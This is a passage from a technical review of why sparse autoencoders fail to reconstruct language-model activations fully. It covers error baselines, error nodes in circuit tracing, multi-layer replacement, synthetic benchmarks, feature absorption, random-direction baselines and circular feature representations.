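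Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that last comparison. A step from the current activation towards another one has the direction $x_{\text{other}} - x_{\text{current}}$, so it partly removes the current activation, which SAE errors do not necessarily do. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the direction $x_1 - x_2$, the difference between two unrelated activations. If activations are sums of features, so is this difference, with some features having negative signs. Their second baseline was the difference between two Gaussian samples with the covariance of real activations.

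Both new baselines changed the output more than random vectors did, and less than steps that deleted part of the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment and confirmed his ratio against random vectors, but the KL divergence of the SAE reconstructions was generally similar to that of the new baselines. At layer 6 the KL divergences were nearly equal for SAEs with a range of L0 values. Agreement varied considerably at other layers, and they did not explain why.

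Engels and colleagues cite both follow-up studies as showing that the effect disappears, but only Lee and Heimersheim tested this. The earlier study did not use SAE errors, and Heimersheim later added a note to it saying he was less confident in its result about directions.

Gurnee's basic measurement holds up, but "pathological" is the wrong word for the errors. An SAE error does about as much damage as a typical activation-shaped change of the same length, so it does not lie mainly in directions that GPT-2 ignores. It also does not appear to be concentrated in especially important directions. The Gaussian baseline did nearly as much damage as the one built from real activations, even though its samples match real activations only in mean and covariance. This test therefore can't distinguish an error made of features from noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

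Lee and Heimersheim also tested end-to-end SAEs, which researchers train to preserve the model's output instead of the activation. These usually have a larger squared error but a smaller KL divergence than standard SAEs. When Lee and Heimersheim artificially lengthened the errors, the output changed little up to a length of about 50 and then changed sharply. The average distance between two activations at that layer is 82. So a large error can have almost no effect on the output if training puts it in the right directions. An end-to-end SAE might achieve this by causing the later layers to compute the same output in a different way, so its low KL divergence does not prove that it preserved what the network normally uses.

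The plateaus offer another way to test reconstructions. If GPT-2 builds its activations from latents, an artificial sum of latents should behave like a real activation. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues built such sums in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024). The sums behaved more like real activations when they were built to match the statistics and geometry of the latents, but they still lacked plateaus. What is missing could be in the reconstruction error, or it could be a rule about which latents belong together, which even a dictionary with no error would not reveal.

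### Restoring the linear and nonlinear error separately

An experiment can also add back only part of the error. Engels and colleagues split the error into a linear part, which a linear map of the activation can predict, and a nonlinear remainder. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, they inserted the reconstruction plus each part in turn. They measured the resulting loss on a scale from the loss with the reconstruction alone to the loss of the intact model, which is much stricter than a scale that starts from a zeroed layer.

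Each part of the error restored the loss roughly in proportion to its size, whether measured by length or by variance. The linear error may have restored slightly more than its share. The result held for the SAEs tested, which had an L0 near 60 or a width of 16,384.

This matters most for the nonlinear error, which stayed constant at that layer as dictionaries grew. Restoring it changed the loss appreciably, so it isn't just noise that later layers ignore. A wider dictionary at the same L0 would therefore leave in place a part of the error that raises the loss.

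It is less clear that this part contains anything the network put there. Write $Bx + b$ for the linear error, as before. The inputs to the later layers in the two tests are

$$\hat{x} + e_{\text{nonlinear}} = x - (Bx + b), \qquad \hat{x} + e_{\text{linear}} = x - e_{\text{nonlinear}}$$

The first input is a fixed linear function of the activation. Unless that function maps some direction to zero, it deletes no information and only makes some directions weaker than in the activations the later layers normally receive. Missing features would cause such weakening, but so would the weak directions that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly in the Gaussian data.

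The second input is the activation minus the nonlinear error. By the identity in the previous section, that error is the negative of the nonlinear part of the reconstruction, so subtracting it adds that part to the activation. If an encoder wrongly activates a latent for medicine, the later layers receive medical content that the model never produced. The damage then comes from this added content, so it isn't evidence about what the SAE left out.

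Even if proportionality holds on average, it may not hold for particular behaviours. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) on directions chosen for their influence on the words a model will produce. Sparse combinations of these directions captured a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance in vectors that represented concepts. In a task where the model named members of a category, swapping this small component for another concept's put that concept in the top five outputs in 59 percent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5 percent. The models were proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. The experiments did not test which component an SAE would miss, but they show why a small unexplained fraction could matter a great deal for one task.

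### Error nodes in circuits

Reconstruction error is a practical obstacle when researchers trace how a model reaches an answer. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) kept the error in the explanation. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, and replaced each activation with its reconstruction plus the error. This sum equals the original activation, so the model's output doesn't change. Each latent is a node in a graph of the computation, and the whole error vector at each site and token is one more node, called an *error node*.

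Their main task was choosing between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are". Each input had a partner that differed only in the number of the subject. To measure how much a node matters, they estimated how the preference for one verb form over the other would change if the node took its value from the partner sentence. They kept the nodes with the largest effects as the circuit and set all others to their average values. The circuit's *faithfulness* is the share of the model's performance that remains:

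$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the preference for the correct verb, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the whole model and $\emptyset$ the model with every node averaged.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance in the SAE circuits, while circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. Marks and colleagues point out that this comparison favours the SAE circuits, because one error node is a vector of hundreds of numbers and a neuron is a single number. They therefore removed the error nodes. Performance collapsed when they removed those in the residual stream, and even large circuits could not restore it fully. Removing the error nodes of the attention blocks and MLPs did less harm.

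The difference between sites can be explained simply, without reference to features. An attention block or MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so an error in that output leaves the rest of the stream intact, whereas an error in the residual stream itself affects everything that earlier layers have added. Gurnee's smaller gap for attention outputs fits this explanation.

The errors in this study accounted for only 1 to 15 percent of the variance, but they may have affected a larger share of the content, which would make the collapse less surprising. Delisle and Tan found that one direction held 82 percent of the variance in the middle layer of the same model. If an SAE reconstructs that direction well, an error of 3 percent of the total variance would be about 17 percent of the variance in the other directions.

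In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues removed the circuit and kept the rest of the model. Removing a few latents eliminated the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every error node left in place. In this task, the latents seem to hold most of the information about singular and plural, and the later layers need the errors for something else, perhaps to keep the activation within the range they can process. The result might differ for a task that depends on rarer knowledge.

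Later work has kept the method. *RelP* (2025) estimates each node's effect differently and again finds that removing residual-stream errors is severely disruptive, while removing other errors matters less. It uses the same SAEs on the same model, so it confirms the finding but doesn't test it on new dictionaries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) compares neurons with SAEs from Llama Scope on the same verb task, and also includes an error node in the circuit whenever the node's estimated effect is large enough. The size of such a circuit is therefore a poor measure of how much of it people can interpret.

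Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes accounted for a smaller share of the total effect in circuits from better SAEs. How much computation passes through errors must therefore depend on the dictionary as well as the model.

### Paths through unexplained computation

Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied the idea to an 18-layer language model at Anthropic. They used *transcoders*, which resemble SAEs but predict a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activation they receive. Their transcoder replaced the model's MLPs, and each of its latents could write to several later layers. For a given prompt, they added back the difference between the true and predicted MLP outputs and fixed the pattern of attention between tokens. The replacement then gave exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. The added errors guarantee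 this match, so it is not evidence that the latents explain the output.

The result is an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each node influences later ones. To measure how much of the influence goes through understood parts, Ameisen and colleagues weighted every path from the input tokens to the output by its strength. According to Shi and colleagues, paths that avoided error nodes carried 61 percent of the total in a dictionary of 10 million latents, and paths through error nodes carried the other 39 percent. With separate transcoders for each layer and the same total number of latents, the share passing through error nodes was 63 percent.

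Most of that improvement seems to come from shorter paths. A second score, which counts single links instead of whole paths, rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, while the average path shortened from 3.7 links to 2.3. If every link independently had the same chance of avoiding an error, the share of clean paths would be roughly

$$0.78^{3.7} = 0.40 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$$

These values are close to the reported 0.37 and 0.61. With the better links but the longer paths, the result would be only 0.44. The calculation is rough because it treats all paths as having the average length, but it shows how a modest gap at each step becomes a large one over many steps. With equally good dictionaries, much more could go unexplained in a model with more layers or on a task that needs more steps of reasoning.

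The 39 percent concerns errors in predicting MLP outputs and is not a share of variance, so it can't be compared with an FVU of 0.39. It also can't be converted directly into how often the method works. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Replacing several layers at once

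Error nodes keep the activations passed to later layers the same as in the original model. Without them, when SAEs replace several layers, each later SAE receives an activation altered by the earlier ones, a kind of input it wasn't trained on. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the quality of the individual reconstructions by using two kinds of replacement. In *teacher-forced* replacement, every SAE receives the activation from an unmodified run of the model, while in *sequential* replacement it receives whatever the previous replacements have produced.

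They also proposed a different training target. Much of the residual stream at one layer is a linear function of the residual stream a few layers earlier, so ordinary SAEs spend latents on representing the same information again. A residualized SAE, or ReSAE, learns only the new part. If $h_m$ is the activation at the $m$-th chosen layer, a regression first finds the matrix $A_m$ and vector $c_m$ that best predict the next chosen layer. The SAE then trains on the remainder:

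$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m)$$

To reconstruct the full activation, the method applies the linear map to the previous reconstruction and adds the new SAE's output:

$$\hat{h}_{m+1} = A_m \hat{h}_m + c_m + \hat{r}_{m+1}$$

Poduval and colleagues replaced four layers of Pythia-1.4B, using dictionaries of 65,536 latents with between 40 and 320 active. The ordinary SAEs explained 82 to 90 percent of the variance and the ReSAEs 78 to 86 percent, but the ReSAEs gave the lower loss under teacher forcing at every sparsity level. With 320 active latents, their loss was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the intact model.

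Errors built up across layers when Poduval and colleagues replaced four to seven layers of Gemma 2 9B, with 160 active latents in each dictionary. With ReSAEs, the loss rose by 0.03 to 0.06 under teacher forcing but by 0.74 to 1.09 in sequence. Ordinary SAEs in sequence raised it by 1.59 to 2.37, which divides the typical probability of the correct token by 5 to 11.

One reason for the difference is that a ReSAE can draw on more latents for each reconstruction. An ordinary SAE must reconstruct the whole activation with its own 160 latents, even if the previous layer's SAE has just done so. A ReSAE carries the earlier reconstruction forward through the linear map and adds 160 more latents, so by the fourth chosen layer the activation can draw on up to 640. Both methods use the same total number of latents across the model, but the ReSAE doesn't discard and rebuild information at every stage.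 Some of the damage in sequential replacement therefore comes from how researchers combine dictionaries, and would occur even if each dictionary were fairly good.

For ordinary SAEs on Pythia, replacing all four layers together raised the loss by much less than the sum of the four separate increases, especially with few active latents. This makes sense if the same information goes missing at several layers, since the model can lose it only once. For ReSAEs with at least 80 active latents, the combined increase was much closer to the sum.

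ReSAEs did worse than ordinary SAEs on some measures. In sequential replacement on Pythia, ordinary SAEs gave a lower loss when few latents were active, and ReSAEs overtook them only at 160. ReSAE latents were better for detecting properties such as the topic of a news report, but worse in most tests of removing a misleading cue from a classifier without harming the rest. Still, the main result shows that a dictionary can explain less variance yet do less damage, so reducing the FVU is not always the best way to preserve what the network uses.

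### From damage to causes

Removing the error left by GPT-4's largest dictionary harms the model as much as cutting its training compute by 90 percent, so it is implausible that the error is all noise that the model ignores. Smith's strong feature hypothesis could still be true, because the error may consist of features that the dictionary lacks.

Removing the error can't show whether the missing part was one feature, a hundred features or a dense signal, because the later layers receive only $\hat{x}$ and respond to it in the same way in each case. They may also perform badly because $\hat{x}$ is unlike any activation they received in training.

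Missing features should do harm on particular tokens and a missing dense signal on almost all of them, so the pattern of damage across tokens could help tell the two apart. Gurnee found that the reconstructions' excess damage was not due to a few extreme tokens, since the whole distribution had shifted. Still, at one layer and position, many reconstructions did about as much harm as random changes, while others did far more. Tokens with high damage at one layer tended to have high damage at others, but he saw no obvious pattern in which tokens these were and no correlation with how common they were.

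Missing features that depend on context could explain the variation between tokens, and a dense signal could explain the general shift. But the comparison used random vectors, which understate the damage expected on every token. Repeating it with changes that resemble real activations would show which tokens are still damaged unusually. Researchers could then add latents from a wider dictionary one at a time and check whether each restores the predictions on tokens where the property it represents occurs. If this recovered most of the lost performance, missing features would be the best explanation for the loss.

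## Tests with known features and with random baselines

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real model, so nobody can check a dictionary against it. Synthetic data avoid this problem. Researchers choose some feature directions, decide how often each feature occurs, add up the active ones and train an SAE on the sums. The linear representation hypothesis is then true by construction, and any error comes from the SAE's size or training. Researchers also run a control in which they prevent an SAE from learning the right directions and measure how low its error gets.

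### Error when every feature is linear

The largest of these tests is *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which generates activations of 768 numbers from 16,384 features, about 34 of which are active on each input. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 belong to a hierarchy in which a feature can occur only when its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend a dictionary of only 4,096 latents because they expect dictionaries for real models to be smaller than the true list of features too.

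In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on the benchmark and found an FVU between 0.10 and 0.23 with 20 active latents, and between 0.05 and 0.16 with 100. Published SAEs for large models have an FVU of roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Discrete, linear features can therefore produce an error approaching that of SAEs on large models, even without noise or a dense component.

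Some of this error probably comes from features that the dictionary has no room for. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an oracle that could isolate that part. Its decoder holds the true directions of the 4,096 most frequent features, and its encoder returns their exact strengths, so its error comes only from the features it leaves out. But subtracting the oracle's error from a trained SAE's error would not give the error that training introduced, because a trained SAE can reduce its error by learning the wrong directions.

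Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) show in *Sparse but Wrong* how this happens when L0 is too low. They used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, so there was no superposition, and an average of 11 features were active on each input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed in parts of features that tend to occur with its own, and negative parts of features that tend not to. This SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary with the correct directions under the same limit.

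A smaller example shows why mixing helps. Suppose two perpendicular features, each of strength 1, occur together on 30 percent of tokens and alone on 10 percent each, and the SAE may use only one latent per token. With the correct directions $y_1$ and $y_2$, it misses one feature whenever both are present, so the average squared error is 0.30. Now replace the directions with $0.8y_1 + 0.6y_2$ and $0.6y_1 + 0.8y_2$. A token with both features has an error of only 0.04, and a token with one has an error of 0.36. The average falls to

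$$0.3 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.084$$

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training will move away from it even if it starts there. Recovering from an L0 that starts too low is also difficult. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents. An L0 that is too high also makes latents mix features, though many latents remain correct.

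The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so "Sparse but Wrong" estimates it from the SAE's decoder. Latents that mix several features share components, so they overlap more. In the toy model, the average absolute cosine similarity between latents was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 that scored best on a measure based on the same idea also gave the best performance at detecting known properties. The paper concludes that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

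If they are right, part of the published error consists of features that the dictionaries could represent but left out because no active latents remained. Mixing also makes the limit on active latents seem to matter less than it does. In the toy model, mixing removed 44 percent of the error that the limit would otherwise have caused. The directions in GPT-4's dictionaries may also have adapted to each limit, so the fitted floor could include many omitted features even though it fell little as the limit rose.

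### The encoder's share of the error

A dictionary with the right directions and enough active latents can still give a poor reconstruction if the encoder chooses the wrong latents. Sparse coding, an older method, runs a separate search for each activation to find its best sparse sum. An SAE's encoder produces an answer in a single pass, which O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, call amortised inference. The *amortisation gap* is the cost of this shortcut. If $\mathcal{L}(x, z)$ is the loss for activation $x$ when the latents have strengths $z$, and the dictionary stays fixed, the gap is

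$$\mathcal{L}\big(x, f(x)\big) - \min_z \mathcal{L}(x, z)$$

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that for the gap to be zero, the encoder must be flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation. The usual SAE encoder may be too simple to do this.

The size of the gap depends on how crowded the space is. In a synthetic test, Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random directions in only 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at once. Suppose each active feature has strength 1 and the encoder reads every feature along its own direction. An active feature then reads about 1. An inactive feature should read 0, but interference from the 20 active ones spreads its reading with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Among nearly 3,200 inactive features, about 40 will read 1 or more by chance. An encoder that keeps the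 20 largest readings therefore keeps mostly inactive features, even if its dictionary is perfect.

In SynthSAEBench, the encoder's form seems to matter much less. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features and scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases detected). The probes averaged 0.974, while the best SAEs reached about 0.88. A probe decides whether a feature is present by comparing a linear reading with a threshold, as a latent in a JumpReLU encoder does. An encoder of the usual form could therefore detect these features almost perfectly, but SAE training does not find the right parameters. The probes did have an advantage, because they were trained with labels for when each feature was present.

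The gap also looks small on real activations, since the iterative search that Engels and colleagues tried on Gemma Scope reduced the total error only slightly. A better search might have reduced the error further, so this reduction is a lower bound on the gap.

### When recovery is guaranteed

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask when an SAE must find the true features. They analyse a simplified SAE with no biases, whose encoder matrix is the transpose of its decoder matrix. They assume that features occur independently and that the directions of overlapping features point at least partly away from each other. As the probability that a feature is absent approaches 1, the true directions minimise the reconstruction error, provided the dictionary is large enough. If the dictionary has exactly as many latents as there are features, that solution is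 unique apart from the order of the latents.

In this limit, an input that contains any feature nearly always contains just one. Cui and colleagues suggest that sparsity explains why SAEs work in practice, but real activations probably contain dozens of active features, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. SAEs may still do well outside the limit, because dozens of features can be active in a space of thousands of dimensions with little interference. The probes on SynthSAEBench show this for a smaller space.

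In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions. Their directions are 120 degrees apart and their strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so their contributions partly cancel. The SAE returns 0.3 for the first feature and zero for the others, and its reconstruction misses 25 percent of the activation's squared length.

In the second example, two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation contains only their difference, 0.2. The SAE returns 0.2 for one feature and zero for the other. Both values are wrong, but the reconstruction error is exactly zero because together they reproduce the 0.2 in the activation.

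### Low error with the wrong latents

Absorption also produces wrong latents without any reconstruction error. The section on dictionary size described a latent for words beginning with S that did not activate on "short". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the hierarchy between the two features: every occurrence of "short" is also a word beginning with S.

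Let $y_S$ and $y_{\text{short}}$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and let each feature have strength 1 when present. Suppose that 5 percent of tokens are "short" and 20 percent are other words beginning with S, which are the frequencies of the child and parent features in the paper's toy model. The table compares a dictionary with one latent per feature to a dictionary after absorption.

| Token | Activation | One latent per feature | After absorption |
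|---|---|---|---|
| Other S words, 20% | $y_S$ | S latent at 1 | S latent at 1 |
| "short", 5% | $y_S + y_{\text{short}}$ | S latent at 1, "short" latent at 1 | "short" latent at 1, with direction $y_S + y_{\text{short}}$ |
| Average active latents | | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Reconstruction error | | 0 | 0 |

After absorption, the S latent's encoder takes the dot product of the activation with $y_S - y_{\text{short}}$. The result is 1 on other S words and $1 - 1 = 0$ on "short", so the latent turns off there. Any penalty on the number of active latents favours this dictionary. An L1 penalty does too, although absorption reduces it less if every direction must have unit length. The "short" latent then needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, and the average sum of strengths falls only from 0.30 to 0.27.

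Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four features in 50 dimensions. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one could occur only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution.

Absorption can also add to the reconstruction error if feature strengths vary. In a second version of the toy model, the parent feature's strength varied around 1. The child's latent supplied about 0.78 of the parent's direction whenever it was active, and the parent's latent added the rest. Latents can't have negative strengths, so the parent's latent can't subtract the excess when the parent's strength is below that. If the parent's true strength were 0.5, the reconstruction would overstate it by about 0.28.

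In Gemma 2 2B, the direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S direction. But the latent fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the main S latent does on its own words, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the "short" latent, it lost most of its effect on the model's spelling. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope. Someone who searched those SAEs for a latent that marks deception, for example, could find a convincing one that misses particular cases, and a small reconstruction error would not rule this out.

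In the crowded test by Korznikov and colleagues, reconstruction was an even poorer guide to recovery. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct L0. When all 3,200 features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance. One of those three, BatchTopK, learned only three directions with a cosine above 0.8 to a true feature, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. When the frequencies varied widely, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

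A score of 67 percent sounds respectable, but random directions would do almost as well. Take any activation of unit length in $n$ dimensions and a dictionary of random directions. Choose the $k$ directions with the largest cosines to the activation, and let $r$ be the sum of the squares of those cosines. Adding these directions in proportion to their cosines builds up the activation, but it also adds stray components with a total squared length of about $r$. With the best overall scaling, the unexplained fraction is

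$$\text{FVU}_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{1}{1 + r}$$

For the crowded test, with 20 of 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, $r$ is about 1.6, so a random dictionary would explain a little over 60 percent of the variance. The three failing designs had learned almost nothing beyond this random baseline.

Crowding can even make reconstruction easier for an SAE with a more powerful encoder. In a matching pursuit SAE, the encoder chooses latents one at a time, each to fit what remains after the previous ones. On SynthSAEBench, these SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error of the five designs tested but matched the true features poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more. As overlap increased, the matching pursuit SAEs explained more variance, but their F1 scores fell. The estimated variance explained by a random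 dictionary with 25 of 4,096 latents active also rises, from about 12 percent in 1,536 dimensions to 44 percent in 256.

Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct the activation from the first 128 latents alone, also from the first 512, and so on. They had the best F1 scores on the benchmark but reconstructed poorly, so choosing a dictionary by reconstruction error would have favoured matching pursuit over the design that best matched the known features.

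### Random baselines on language models

The true features of a real model are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions whose learning was restricted. One version fixes the decoder's directions at random values and trains only the encoder. Another fixes the encoder at random directions, which determine what text activates each latent, and trains the decoder and the thresholds. A third, "soft-frozen" version trains both parts but keeps each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

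The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most useful latent, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language its people speak.

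| Dictionary | FVU | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder, with the covariance of real activations | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random decoder, all directions equally likely | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Random encoder, all directions equally likely | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, including on reconstruction. The claim is reasonable for some downstream scores but too strong for reconstruction. The soft-frozen SAE leaves about 45 percent more variance unexplained than the trained one. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 on editing.

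The random decoder's score hardly depends on the model, apart from its number of dimensions. The formula above predicts that a dictionary of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, with an L0 of 160, will explain 41 percent of the variance. The measured values, from two layers and two kinds of SAE, were between 40 and 46 percent. For Llama, the prediction is 30 percent and the measured values were 27 and 29 percent. The formula uses only the number of dimensions, the dictionary size and L0, so its prediction would be the same for activations with no features in them.

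In layer 12 of Gemma, fully trained SAEs explained 85 percent of the variance and SAEs with random directions explained 43 percent, so about half of the full score is available without learning any directions. Drawing the random directions with the covariance of real activations raises their score to 57 percent, still without any features. The remaining 28 points need more than covariance, but they could come equally from features or from other structure that a dictionary can fit.

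The soft-frozen result is harder to interpret, because those directions are less random than the name implies. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its start $r_0$ has the form

$$d = 0.8\, r_0 + 0.6\, u$$

where $u$ can be any unit vector perpendicular to $r_0$. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted region around any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. But a latent doesn't have to match a feature that closely to be useful. Training can set $u$ to a feature's direction and give the latent a cosine of 0.6 with it, where a random direction would typically have 0.02. The encoder has no such restriction and can learn exactly when the feature occurs. It is therefore unsurprising that the latents looked interpretable, with an average score of 0.88 against 0.90 for the trained SAE when a language model predicted their activity from written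 descriptions.

This baseline still shows that a dictionary can reach a fairly low error without accurate directions. At the 0.8 limit, the random part makes up 64 percent of a direction's squared length. Such directions left 22 percent of the variance unexplained. The widest Gemma Scope dictionary discussed earlier left about the same share, although it was for a larger model and used fewer active latents.

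Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of single-latent probing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will correlate with almost any property by chance. Even with a random encoder, about 30 percent of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

According to Korznikov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs identify features even in randomly initialised transformers, which have no learned structure. A plausible explanation is that a random transformer's activations still depend on the tokens in real text, so an SAE can find latents for words or groups of words even though the network has learned nothing. Interpretable latents can therefore reflect the data alone. This does not imply that the latents in a trained model are spurious, but showing that the model learned them requires a comparison with a random network.

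### Disagreement between training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. The training curves in Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because reconstruction becomes nearly as good as it will get while the directions still depend heavily on their random starting points. A JumpReLU SAE on Gemma explained 80 percent of the variance after 5 percent of its training steps and 82 percent after 10 percent, compared with 86 percent at the end. After 10 percent of the steps, most of its directions still had a cosine of about 0.8 with their starting points.

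Two such runs can look different even when they have learned the same thing. Suppose a latent in each run has learned the same feature direction $u$, but the latents started from different random directions $r_0$ and $r_0'$ and ended as $0.8r_0 + 0.6u$ and $0.8r_0' + 0.6u$. In a space of thousands of dimensions, $r_0$ and $r_0'$ are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the latents is about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. Leask and colleagues counted a match only at 0.7 or above, so these latents would not count as a match.

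Disagreement between runs can therefore mean that the loss stopped constraining the directions before they settled, even though the features exist. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiment supports this reading, since a small change to the loss made almost all of the most influential latents reproducible without raising the error. Agreement doesn't prove that the features are correct either. Absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature implies another, so separate runs should tend to have the same flaw.

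### How closely the synthetic data resemble real activations

The toy models are deliberately simple. The absorption model has four perpendicular features, and the main model for L0 has 50. These models show that a failure can occur and why, but only tests on language models can measure how often it happens there. Chanin and colleagues ran such tests for absorption.

The crowded test is unrealistic in a different way. Korznikov and colleagues argue that adding realistic correlations between its independent features could only make the task harder, but its random directions in 100 dimensions overlap much more than they would in a language model. The cosine between a feature and its closest neighbour is typically about 0.35 in this test and 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would overlap about as much as those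 in their benchmark. TopK succeeded in the crowded test, but on Gemma its random baselines were as competitive as those of other designs.

SynthSAEBench is the closest of the three to real activations. Its activations have about the same average length as those in a layer of Pythia-160M, and it reproduces several patterns seen in language models. For example, SAEs do worse than probes, and Matryoshka SAEs learn good latents but reconstruct activations poorly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that it models hierarchy and correlation crudely and omits any geometry beyond random overlap. Nobody knows the right number of features or degree of correlation, so these settings are guesses.

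They conclude from the benchmark that the bottleneck is SAE design and training, not the representation hypothesis. SAE design and training are the bottleneck in their data, where the hypothesis is true by construction, but the benchmark can't test whether it is true of language models. It does show that an error of roughly the published size could arise even if every feature were discrete and linear. The random baselines show that low error isn't strong evidence for the hypothesis either, since a dictionary of mostly random directions can reach a moderately low error. An SAE can even reconstruct perfectly with latents that misrepresent the features.

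Comparing hypotheses would be more informative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose building synthetic datasets under several accounts of representation, including one in which features lie on curved surfaces, and checking which datasets make SAEs train as they do on language models.

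## Curved representations and the error they leave

A standard SAE assigns each feature a single direction. But some properties vary continuously, and a few are cyclic, like the day of the week. If a model arranges the values of such a property along a curve, an SAE has to approximate the curve with directions. This approximation can leave an error even when the dictionary covers every feature.

### Circles for days and months

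*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that assigns a vector of one or more numbers to each input on which it is active. Many features with more than one dimension can be split into several features. Latitude and longitude give two numbers for each place, but they can count as two one-dimensional features if they vary independently. Dog breeds that each have their own axis can also be split, because they never occur together. A multidimensional feature is *irreducible* if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it in either of these ways. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical position, and almost every point needs both coordinates. The values of an irreducible feature trace a shape called a feature manifold.

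Real data fit these definitions only approximately, so the paper replaces them with two scores. The first is the smallest mutual information between the coordinates across all rotations, which is low when the feature splits into independent parts. The second is the largest share of points that lie within a narrow band around any one line, which is high when the feature is a mixture of things that do not occur together.

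Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for manifolds. Two directions are enough to span the plane of a circle, but then nearly every point needs two active latents, and the sparsity penalty applies to both. They therefore expected a large dictionary to learn many latents around the circle, with neighbouring latents pointing in similar directions. They grouped latents by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and examined the shapes. In GPT-2 they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. In Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months.

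They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models did arithmetic with days and months, such as working out which day is two days after Monday. They conclude that the models compute with these circles. The Mistral circle for days also represented time as continuous, which seven unrelated directions would not explain.

The search can find only manifolds that an SAE already reconstructs, so the circles it found are not missing from the reconstruction. They are relevant to the error because they are an example of a kind of structure that dictionaries have to approximate.

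### How much error a circle leaves

Suppose a feature's values fill a circle of radius 1, and a dictionary has $n$ latents whose directions are evenly spaced around it. If only one latent may be active, the nearest direction is at most $\pi/n$ radians away. For a point at an angle $\varphi$ from that direction, the best strength is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. The average over the circle is

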